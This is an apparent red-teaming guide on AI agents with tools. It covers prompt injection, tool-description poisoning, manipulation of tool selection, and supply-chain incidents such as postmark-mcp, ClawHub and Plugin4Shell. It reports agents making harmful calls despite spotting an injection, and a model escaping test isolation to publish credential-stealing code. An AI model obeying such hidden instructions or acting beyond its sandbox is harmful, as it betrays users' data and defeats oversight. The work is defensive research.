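The scenarios were built to go wrong, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The testing model, playing the user, also kept sending follow-up messages until harm occurred or it ran out of turns. The judges traced the harm to the agent's response to the opening request in only 1.1% of scenarios, so a tester who stopped after one message would have missed most of the harm.

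The results also depend heavily on how many judges must agree. The published rates count harm only when two judge models agree that it occurred. If one were enough, the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 would rise from 7.6% to 28.4%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.6% to 50.0%.

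## How does access to tools add to what must be tested?

The agent that posted a customer's records to a shared channel could do so only because it had a tool for posting messages. Tools add to a red team's work because they turn a model's wrong output into an action, can be combined to cause harm that no single tool allows, and let the agent act with its user's authority, which an attacker can exploit.

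### From output to action

Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, cites deployed agents that accidentally deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein argues that these incidents happened because the agents had tools for irreversible actions. With only analysis tools, they could have misled their users but not deleted anything.

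Anthropic points out that NIST's security frameworks do not cover an agent that works normally, stays within its permissions and still does harm. A red team should therefore check whether someone could undo the results of even ordinary requests, because a payment may be impossible to recover, unlike a bad draft that can be deleted.

### Harm from combined tools

Some actions are harmful only in combination. In one test by CAISI, the attacker wanted the agent to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent email, and then demand a ransom from the user. An agent that can read and send files can steal them, but the user has a reason to pay a ransom only if the agent can also delete the originals. Adding a delete function to the office assistant would therefore make its existing mail tool more dangerous.

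Long chains of actions also complicate scoring. If an agent carries out each of five steps 90% of the time, it completes all five only 59% of the time. A test that counts only complete chains would record a failed attack even if the agent had sent files to a stranger before failing a later step.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, gave the ploy's victim this name and described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The company let the compiler write to its own folder to record usage statistics. The same folder also held the company's billing records.

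Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using.

Hardy observes that the code that saved the debugging information was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file. An agent's developers face the same difficulty, because a new permission can make old behaviour dangerous even if the model hasn't changed.

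The office assistant has the employee's authority over her mail and files, and it reads text from strangers who have none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this could lead to an unauthorised payment. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

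An agent's decision depends on the wording of everything in its context, so a red team has to test the same permission with many different texts. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, followed fixed rules, so an engineer could trace the error through the code.

An agent's own user can exploit it too. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access and runs the query. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would prevent this, but it did not prevent EchoLeak, where the attacker wanted data the user was allowed to see. Testers therefore need user accounts with different permissions as well as hostile emails and documents.

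Red teams also need to know what each tool's credentials allow. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that the risk is greater when an agent's permissions are broader or last longer than its task requires. For example, a calendar tool might only need to add meetings but hold a key that also lets it delete them.

### What different tools allow

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), which followed a workshop with about 140 experts, classifies agents by what their tools can change and whether they work in a trusted environment. The table paraphrases its examples.

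| Environment | Read only | Limited changes | Broad changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from a document store | Operating one application | Writing code in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching on the open web | Using a web browser | Controlling a whole computer |

A read-only tool changes nothing directly, so testers mostly look for false answers and leaks. If a tool can write data or make payments, they also need to check what it changed. When the tool has one narrow purpose, such as sending payments, the red team can at least list the main ways it could go wrong: the wrong recipient, the wrong amount, or a payment the user never requested. These errors may do serious damage, but testers know which records to examine.

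Testers cannot list everything an agent could do with a tool that runs code, because a program can do whatever the computer and its permissions allow. They therefore have to examine the machine as well as the agent. If the developer relies on a sandbox to contain the code, they also have to test the sandbox itself.

Control of a whole computer gives an agent even broader access. The agent reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, so it can operate any application the user has open or is logged in to. Any text on the screen could contain an injection, including text in an application unrelated to the task.

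General-purpose tools also make an agent's list of tools a poor guide to what it can do. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if it has the login details, or by running code if it has an access key. If a company removed the dedicated tool, the agent might still reach the files through the browser or by running code.

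Stein studied 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and found that the share of use going to tools for acting, rather than perceiving or reasoning, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The rise came mainly from general-purpose tools for controlling browsers and computers. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show how often agents called each tool, and software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Most of the tools for acting supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly.

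### The CAISI study

CAISI tested several of these harms in a study published in January 2025 and updated in December 2025. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo's simulated environments. The model is now old, so the success rates do not describe current agents, but the study still shows how much a result depends on the choice of attack, the attacker's goal and the number of attempts.

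CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and extending it to cover three more risks. To test whether an attacker could make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, they gave it a command line on an isolated Linux system that stood in for the user's computer. For mass data theft, the attacker's goals included making the agent send all the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. For automated phishing, the attacker wanted the agent to send everyone the user was meeting a personalised email with a link that supposedly led to meeting notes. CAISI frequently got the agent to follow the malicious instructions in all three areas.

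The staff also compared existing attacks with new ones in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, where the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then ran a red-teaming exercise to develop attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of Workspace's user tasks and measured them on the rest, so an attack could not succeed often merely by exploiting details of the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

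The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments, although the red team had developed them only in Workspace. A real attacker may therefore succeed without knowing much about the victim's system.

Both measurements used the same model. It resisted the older attacks much better than the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had, so a red team using only those attacks would have correctly reported an improvement but badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do. However, both percentages are for the strongest attack of their kind, and a less skilled attacker might succeed less often.

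### Five tasks and one average

CAISI then compared five attacker goals. The table adds the tools that each one requires and the harm it could cause.

| Attacker's goal | Tools required | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless email to a stranger | Mail | Little or none |
| Download and run a malicious script | Command line | The attacker takes over the computer |
| Send a two-factor login code to a stranger | Mail | The attacker gets into one of the user's accounts |
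| Send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day | Calendar and mail | The user's contacts lose money or passwords |
| Steal and delete the five largest files, then demand a ransom | File storage and mail | Data theft, data loss and extortion |

The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by goal. The malicious script had a high success rate and severe consequences. Once it is running, the attacker may no longer need the model's cooperation. Stealing a large amount of data had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because one success could do so much damage.

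An average can make a dangerous agent look no worse than a fairly safe one. Suppose one agent sends the harmless email in 97% of attacks and runs the malicious script in 17%, while another has the reverse rates. Both average 57%, but the second is far more dangerous.

Weighting each success rate by the damage can reverse the order of the risks. If the ransom attack works 5% of the time and does 100 times as much damage as an attack that works 95% of the time, the ransom attack does about five times as much damage per attempt on average. These weights are hard to estimate. They also differ between companies, because a stolen login code matters more if it opens a bank account than a newsletter subscription. If a red team reports each task's success rate separately, each company can apply its own weights.

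### Repeated attempts

Most tests, including AgentDojo's standard one, give each attack a single attempt. When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average rose to 80%. For independent tries with *p* = 0.57 and *k* = 25, the formula for at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives:

1 − 0.43^25 ≈ 0.9999999993

This formula predicts a rate of about 82% after two tries, slightly higher than the actual rate after 25.

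The formula overestimates the result when *p* is an average over attacks with different chances of success. The rates in the next table are invented, but they reproduce both of CAISI's averages.

| Task | Success on one try | At least one success in 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Almost 100% |
| B | 90% | Almost 100% |
| C | 85% | Almost 100% |
| D | 15% | 98% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

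Most of the increase comes from task D. It looks fairly safe after a single attempt, but an attacker who can keep trying will almost certainly succeed. Task E keeps the average at 80% no matter how often the attacker tries.

CAISI's real rates were different, but if every attack had worked at least 10% of the time, the average success rate after 25 independent tries would have been at least 93%. Success rates may vary between the five tasks, and the same attack may also work better during one user request than another.

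Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The average success rate on one try stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to work, but gave a small chance to others that had almost none before, and a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

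*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied the same effect in data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. For most models, the average over all prompts fell much more slowly, roughly in proportion to *k*^−*b*, where *b* is a constant that depends on the model. If *b* were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need four times as many attempts to halve the average chance of failure. The slow decline came from a small number of prompts with extremely low success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt eventually worked against it, and the average success rate of attacks on it rose faster.

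Successes can be even more concentrated in a more resistant model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on controlling a computer, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, and all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. Each scenario received 200 attempts, so if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the same number of successes would have been spread across about nine scenarios.

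It is hard to tell from 25 tries whether an attack never works or only rarely does. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 78% chance of failing 25 times in a row. CAISI's 80% success rate might therefore have risen further with more attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that the formula behind this calculation may not hold for adaptive attacks. It may underestimate an attacker who learns from each failure.

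The number of attempts to test depends on how many a real attacker could make before being stopped. Sending an office assistant 25 emails takes little effort, but Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. If nobody monitors the assistant, the success rate over many attempts is the more realistic measure. If the company would notice and block the sender after a few failures, the red team should count only the attempts made before the block.

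## How can a third-party tool mislead an agent?

The maker of a connected tool can mislead an agent through the tool's description, which enters the model's context before the model chooses which tools to call. Hostile instructions in the calendar tool's description can therefore change how the office assistant handles mail, even if the assistant never calls the calendar tool. An outsider's email can affect the assistant only if the assistant reads it.

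Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, the agent's software asks each connected server for a list of its tools. It then passes the tools' descriptions to the model, including any descriptions of their inputs. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that the protocol sets no limits on a description's length or content.

A model relies on a tool's description to learn how to use it, so it has good reason to follow the instructions there. These may include legitimate requirements, such as looking up a customer's number before requesting a refund. A malicious developer can present a harmful step as a similar requirement, and the model has no reliable way to tell the difference. The user is unlikely to notice either, because most apps show only the tool's name or a short summary.

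### Invariant Labs' disclosure

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security products for agents. Its researchers gave Cursor, a coding agent, a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description made Cursor read the user's private login keys and send them to the tool's server as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the full input, so the user could not see the keys.

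The researchers then connected Cursor to two servers, a legitimate one with a mail tool and a malicious one with the adding tool. When the user asked Cursor to send an email, it sent the message to the attacker instead of the person the user had named. Cursor called only the mail tool, so the malicious tool did not appear in the record of calls. The only sign of the attack was the wrong address in the details of the mail call. Invariant Labs did not report how often either attack worked.

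### Five threats

Third-party tools carry other risks besides poisoned descriptions. The *MCP Top 10*, a draft list from the nonprofit security group OWASP, has separate entries for tool poisoning, supply-chain tampering and command injection, in which hostile input makes a program run an attacker's commands.

The table compares five threats with their counterparts in ordinary software, where developers build programs from packages, ready-made code that they download from others.

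| Threat | What a tester checks | Counterpart in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that is malicious from the start | The full text the model receives, and what the tool does with the data it gets | A malicious package |
| A tool that changes after approval | Whether the agent's software notices the change and asks for approval again | A harmful update to a trusted package |
| A description that alters how the agent uses other tools | Calls to all the other tools while the suspect tool is connected | A package that tampers with other code in the same program |
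| A description written to win selection over rivals | How often the agent picks each of several equivalent tools | A package promoted with fake downloads or reviews |
| An honest tool with an exploitable flaw | Known flaws, unsafe handling of inputs and excessive permissions | A package with a security hole |

Unlike a malicious package, which normally has to run before it can do harm, a poisoned tool description can do harm as soon as it reaches the model. A sandbox around the tool doesn't prevent this, and a scan of the tool's code may find nothing wrong. Testers therefore need the exact text that the model receives, including the descriptions of individual inputs.

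A tool's labels are also unreliable. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) warned on its blog in March 2026 that a dishonest MCP server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. An app may then skip its usual request for approval. The maintainers added that most apps treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it.

### Changes after approval

A third-party tool can change after a user approves it. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a server announce changes to its list of tools, and the operator of a malicious server would have no reason to announce them. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that an approved server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without being approved again, and that users are often unaware of this.

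The NSA describes an experiment in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it with a hostile one after its second use. The agent then leaked the user's WhatsApp messages, which it could access through a separate, legitimate server. A tester who inspected the tool only at installation would have seen only the harmless description.

In June 2026 Microsoft gave an invented example of how such a change could get past a company's controls. A finance team approves an outside tool for checking suppliers' bank details, without a separate security review. A developer later changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects 30 unpaid invoices and sends the tool a summary of them with its request. The analyst is entitled to see the invoices and the company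 has approved the tool, so no single step looks wrong. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions.

Invariant Labs compares these changes to a known problem with the Python Package Index, a public collection of software packages, where an attacker can add harmful code to a package that people already rely on. Developers protect themselves by pinning packages, which means recording the exact version they checked, often with a hash (a short code computed from the package's contents). If the contents change, the hash no longer matches and the software can refuse the update. Invariant Labs recommends pinning MCP tools in the same way.

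Pinning gives less protection when the tool runs on its maker's computer. A matching hash shows that the description is the same, but the maker can change the program behind it without changing the description. A red team can test whether the agent's software detects a changed description by making a harmless edit on its own copy of the server and checking whether the software asks for approval again. The specification also lets a server offer different tools to users with different permissions, so testers should connect with the same type of account as the people who will use the agent.

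### Influence across tools

One MCP server can influence how an agent uses another, even if they run on separate computers with no connection to each other, because the model reads all the servers' descriptions together. In ordinary software, by contrast, a malicious package can tamper with other code because both run in the same program.

Testing each tool alone would miss attacks in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. A calendar tool whose description contains an instruction to redirect mail looks harmless until the agent also has a mail tool. With ten servers connected, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways for one server's descriptions to affect another server's tools, and an eleventh server adds 20 more. A malicious tool can mislead the agent without ever being called, so testers also have to compare the details of each call with what the user asked for.

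An agent can also confuse tools that have the same name. MCP tool names are expected to be unique only within a server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends that the agent's software tell them apart, for instance by adding a server identifier. The NSA warns that many apps cannot do this reliably, which can let an attacker's tool take the place of a legitimate one. Software developers have a similar problem called dependency confusion, where a program downloads an attacker's public package instead of a company's private package with the same name.

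### Winning selection over rivals

A tool's description can mislead an agent even if it contains no hidden instructions. When several tools do the same job, the model has to choose mainly by their names and descriptions, which the tools' makers wrote. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes an automatic method of rewriting names and descriptions that raised a tool's share of selections from about 20% to as much as 81%, although the competing tools were equally capable. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often.

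Some tool descriptions written to get an agent to choose the tool are little worse than aggressive marketing, but the chosen tool also receives whatever data the agent passes to it. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) considers an attacker whose tool description looks just like an honest one, and notes that after choosing a tool, the agent generally cannot verify what else the tool does. A scanner that looks for hidden instructions would find nothing in such a description.

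A red team can test for this by giving the agent two equivalent tools, swapping their descriptions and checking whether its preference changes with them. *ToolTweak* also tested two defences: rewording the descriptions and filtering out text that a language model rates as statistically unusual. Both made the agent choose more evenly among the tools.

Fake reviews can deceive human developers in much the same way. But a developer usually chooses a package once and can investigate it first, while an agent may choose again for every task.

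### Honest tools with flaws

A tool can be dangerous even if its developers meant no harm, because it may contain a programming mistake. The NSA cites CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program that developers use to test MCP servers. The program accepted input without checking where it came from, which let attackers run their own code. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. Flaws in MCP servers may never be fixed, because many popular servers are no longer maintained, according to the NSA.

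Some flaws are simply missing protections. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, about 41% of which did not check who was connecting to them.

Standard security tests apply here, such as listing the installed versions, looking up known flaws and sending the tool malformed input. But the agent gives attackers another way to reach a flaw. An attacker who cannot contact the calendar tool directly might email the assistant and get it to pass the dangerous input along. Testers therefore need to try hostile input directly and through the agent.

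### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often tool poisoning works. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases, although the paper's breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. Each case paired a harmless user request with a poisoned tool, whose description they added to the descriptions of the server's legitimate tools.

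The researchers counted an attack as a success if the model requested a call that would achieve the attacker's goal through a legitimate tool. They examined the requested calls, not any resulting damage. If the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself, they counted the attack as a failure, even though the tool's description had misled the model. These cases made up 18.9% of the failures, so the success rates understate how often the descriptions influenced the models.

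The researchers tested 16 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. They ran four of them both with and without reasoning, in which the model works through a problem in text before answering, for a total of 20 results. Attack success rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, with an average of 36.5%. The models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so less than 3% of the time. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the hidden instruction.

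The most successful attacks changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. They worked 46.7% of the time on average. A tester who checked only whether the agent had called the right tool would have missed them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. The evidence is strongest for reasoning, which raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four Qwen3 models. The evidence for model size is weaker, because the rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, it was 42%, 27%, 59% and 51%, from the smallest model to the largest.

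A red team could not have predicted these rates by testing tool outputs. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* found that a model may resist hostile text in a tool's output but follow it in a tool's description.

### Newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models in July 2026 and again found large differences between them. They combined each model with 12 frameworks (ready-made software that connects a model to its tools) and 45 attack scenarios. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain interface, included for comparison. The tool calls actually ran, and the researchers planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server to stand in for the attacker's.

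The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time. In 35% of the successes, the attacker's server received a request from the agent, and in 12% it received the secret. Nearly all the other successes involved only reading a file or calling a stand-in tool that recorded the call without sending anything, so they could not have produced a request.

Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The three newest Claude models were all below 2%, compared with 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Mistral's models, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Newer models are therefore not always safer. But greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model more vulnerable, although the MCPTox results might suggest that it does.

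Some models now also recognise the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 tests. But in four of the ten attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

The lowest rates may understate the risk. Every model faced the same attacks, which came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. An adaptive attack could succeed more often.

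The choice of framework made little difference to the average attack success rate, which was between 23.4% and 26.1% for nine of the 12 frameworks. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, partly because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios. But the choice can make a large difference for individual models. The success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine frameworks, so a red team should test the model in the framework the company will use.

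### Who should check the descriptions?

None of the 12 frameworks deliberately checked descriptions for hostile instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent four organisations five reports about this and related problems, and the organisations rejected them all. The developers of MCP's software kit replied that the application using the tools should review the calls. LangChain, which makes one of the frameworks, said its library was supposed to pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft said the attacker would already have to control a server that its documentation describes as trusted.

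Microsoft's argument has some merit, because someone who installs a malicious program can rarely expect other software to make it safe. But a tool on a remote server normally receives only the data the agent sends it. A poisoned description can let the tool's maker influence how the agent uses its access to mail and files, which the user never meant to share with that company.

Automatically scanning tool descriptions offers some protection. Invariant Labs released a scanner for poisoned and altered tools ten days after its disclosure (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Shaikh and Montaruli built their own, which looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason. It missed some attacks because their hostile text was outside the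 description.

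## What has gone wrong with third-party tools in practice?

Attackers have already used third-party tools against people who run agents. In September 2025 a mail tool began copying its users' emails to an outsider, and in early 2026 a public registry listed hundreds of skills that led to malware. In both cases the damage came mainly from ordinary malicious code rather than from instructions hidden in a tool's description to deceive the model. Researchers have since demonstrated weaknesses in how coding agents check plugins and follow installation instructions on company websites.

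### The Postmark mail server

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public collection of software packages, which let agents send mail through Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's own repository. The package worked as expected for 15 versions. In version 1.0.16, the publisher added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

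Users had trusted the package because its name was familiar. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm, and that the attack did not affect its own service.

A tester watching the agent would have seen nothing unusual. Koi found no other change in version 1.0.16, so the model still made a normal request to send an email, and the tool added the extra recipient. To catch this, a red team would have had to examine the emails the tool sent or compare the new code with the old.

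ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, appeared nine days later. The publisher deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation, but the copies on users' computers kept running. Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

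### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a human researcher validated every finding.

Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to what appeared to be a single campaign. These skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and connections to Google Workspace, among other things. Their professional-looking documentation included an instruction to install another program first, which was malware. The Mac version stole saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files, while the Windows version could record keystrokes. A model's resistance to prompt injection would not have protected users who followed the instructions themselves.

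Two of the other six skills were working tools with malicious code that ran during an ordinary search, so a tester who installed them without using them would have found nothing wrong. Another skill was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to an outsider.

Unit 42 notes that Trend Micro, another security company, separately confirmed that skills on ClawHub were distributing the Mac malware. Koi counted listings but did not report how many people had installed the skills.

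Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal. ClawHub then began letting users report skills and scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, according to OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*. These scans may miss malware that users download from elsewhere by following a skill's documentation.

### Downloads and victims

Koi used download numbers to estimate how many organisations the Postmark attack had affected. It started with 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations. It then guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. Only the download figure was measured, and if 5% of the downloads were in use instead of 20%, the estimate would fall to 75 organisations.

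The calculation also treats every download as a different organisation. But one company can download a package many times, because automated systems often fetch it again whenever they rebuild a program. Security scanners also download packages that nobody intends to use. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, which may include the 15 harmless versions. The calculation also errs in the other direction, since a company can download a package once and distribute it to all its staff.

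Attackers can also inflate download counts to make a package look popular, as Pluto Security found in a campaign that used fake extensions for programmers.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an accident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet because the test's isolation had failed. The model treated its surroundings as a simulation and published a package that stole credentials. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the stolen credentials gave access to further systems. A red team that lets an agent publish or install software therefore needs to test its own isolation first.

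Investigating a victim's systems gives better evidence of harm. Trent describes a September 2026 report by the security company Mandiant on a break-in at a software provider. An attacker took over an employee's session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious package. Once installed, the package stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a self-spreading program that reached about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The harm is much clearer than in the Postmark case, but the package was only one step in an attack that began with control of the session.

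### How many tools are flawed or hostile?

Surveys of skills have produced very different results. Unit 42 cites an early February 2026 estimate by the security company Bitdefender, and Trent cites a study by Snyk, another security company, and a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills. The table compares all three with Koi's two counts.

| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
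| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | Malicious skills | About 17% |
| Koi, first count | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | Just under 8% |
| Snyk | Agent skills | Skills with at least one critical issue | About 13% |
| Later analysis | Nearly 100,000 skills | Confirmed malicious skills (157) | About 0.16% |

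The share of skills that Koi found to be malicious fell even though their number rose from 341 to 824, because the registry grew faster. Snyk counted skills with critical issues, which could be honest developers' mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that 283 of the 3,984 skills Snyk scanned, or 7.1%, exposed passwords or access keys. The analysis of nearly 100,000 skills included only confirmed cases, and a single attacker was responsible for more than half of them.

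The survey of remote MCP servers that Shaikh and Montaruli cite measured missing protections and did not assess whether the servers were malicious. Separate reports have identified some malicious servers. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), for example, describes a package that imitated the name of an official MCP server for databases. As soon as it was installed, the package sent out information that included the computer's name.

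False positives can badly distort a survey when hostile tools are rare. Suppose Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner checked a registry of 10,000 tools, 20 of them hostile. At the rates in their own test, it would catch about nine hostile tools and wrongly flag about 719 harmless ones, so almost 99% of its alerts would be false. Counting every alert as a hostile tool would put their share of the registry at 7.3%, when the true share was 0.2%. Koi avoided much of this problem by having a person check each finding, but checking findings can't show how many malicious skills the audit missed.

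### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces for coding agents can pin plugins to reviewed versions. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes how this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

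Users who had chosen a trustworthy marketplace and a reviewed plugin were still exposed. The attack required no action from them, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A plugin runs with the access of the employee who uses the agent, so malicious code could reach the same files and internal systems as the employee.

The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents with the flaw, not agents that someone attacked. To exploit the flaw, an attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin the victim used. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the author turns dishonest, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. AIR demonstrated the flaw with attacks it built itself. In an earlier demonstration, it published a malicious skill and, by its own count, gained control of more than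 26,000 agents.

AIR told all four vendors in June 2026. Digital Matters checked their public pages on 27 September and reported the following:

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

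*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the code received with the pinned version and stops if they differ. Users could easily have missed the update because Anthropic's release notes did not mention it. On 18 September, the flaw still had no CVE identifier, and none of the four vendors had published a security advisory.

A flaw in an agent's own software can also expose users to a hostile MCP server. *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports such a flaw in OpenCode, another coding agent. Before developers patched it, a malicious server could run code on a Windows computer when the user started to sign in. Testing how well the model resists hostile text would not reveal either flaw.

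### Guidance files that named missing packages

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide for AI agents that often includes installation commands. Researchers at Pandex, a security startup, found that some of these files named software packages that did not exist, so anyone could register the names and publish code under them. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that only contacted the researchers' server when installed.

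*Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) describes AI agents that installed packages because they trusted genuine company documentation, which no attacker had altered. The first response from a Fortune 500 company arrived in under an hour, and dozens more followed from large firms and startups. The packages recorded which program had started each installation, and the records pointed to Claude, Codex and Hermes.

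Accounts of the study differ on the numbers. Heaton reports 8,265 files from 6,214 domains, with 120 files (about 1.5%) naming unregistered packages or web domains. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files, 237 faulty references and a first response after four minutes.

The study shows that agents will install such packages, but it gives no success rate, because the researchers could not see how many agents read a file and installed nothing. Most of these files may never be read. Common Crawl, which archives the public web, cites a study of 137,210 domains in which 97% of the llms.txt files had never received a request.

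The researchers' packages did no harm, but Tom's Hardware reports that the team found one case where someone had already used the same method to distribute malware. Registering a missing name keeps attackers from taking it, but the companies still have to correct their files.

Mistaken package names can also spread through skills. Aikido, a security company, describes a package name that a language model invented and people then copied from one skill to another. A researcher registered the name before an attacker could.

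### Testing tools that change

A red team could have tested any of the first 15 versions of postmark-mcp and correctly found nothing wrong, but that result would have been almost no evidence that version 1.0.16 was safe. A test report should therefore record the exact version of each tool, and the red team should retest when that version changes.

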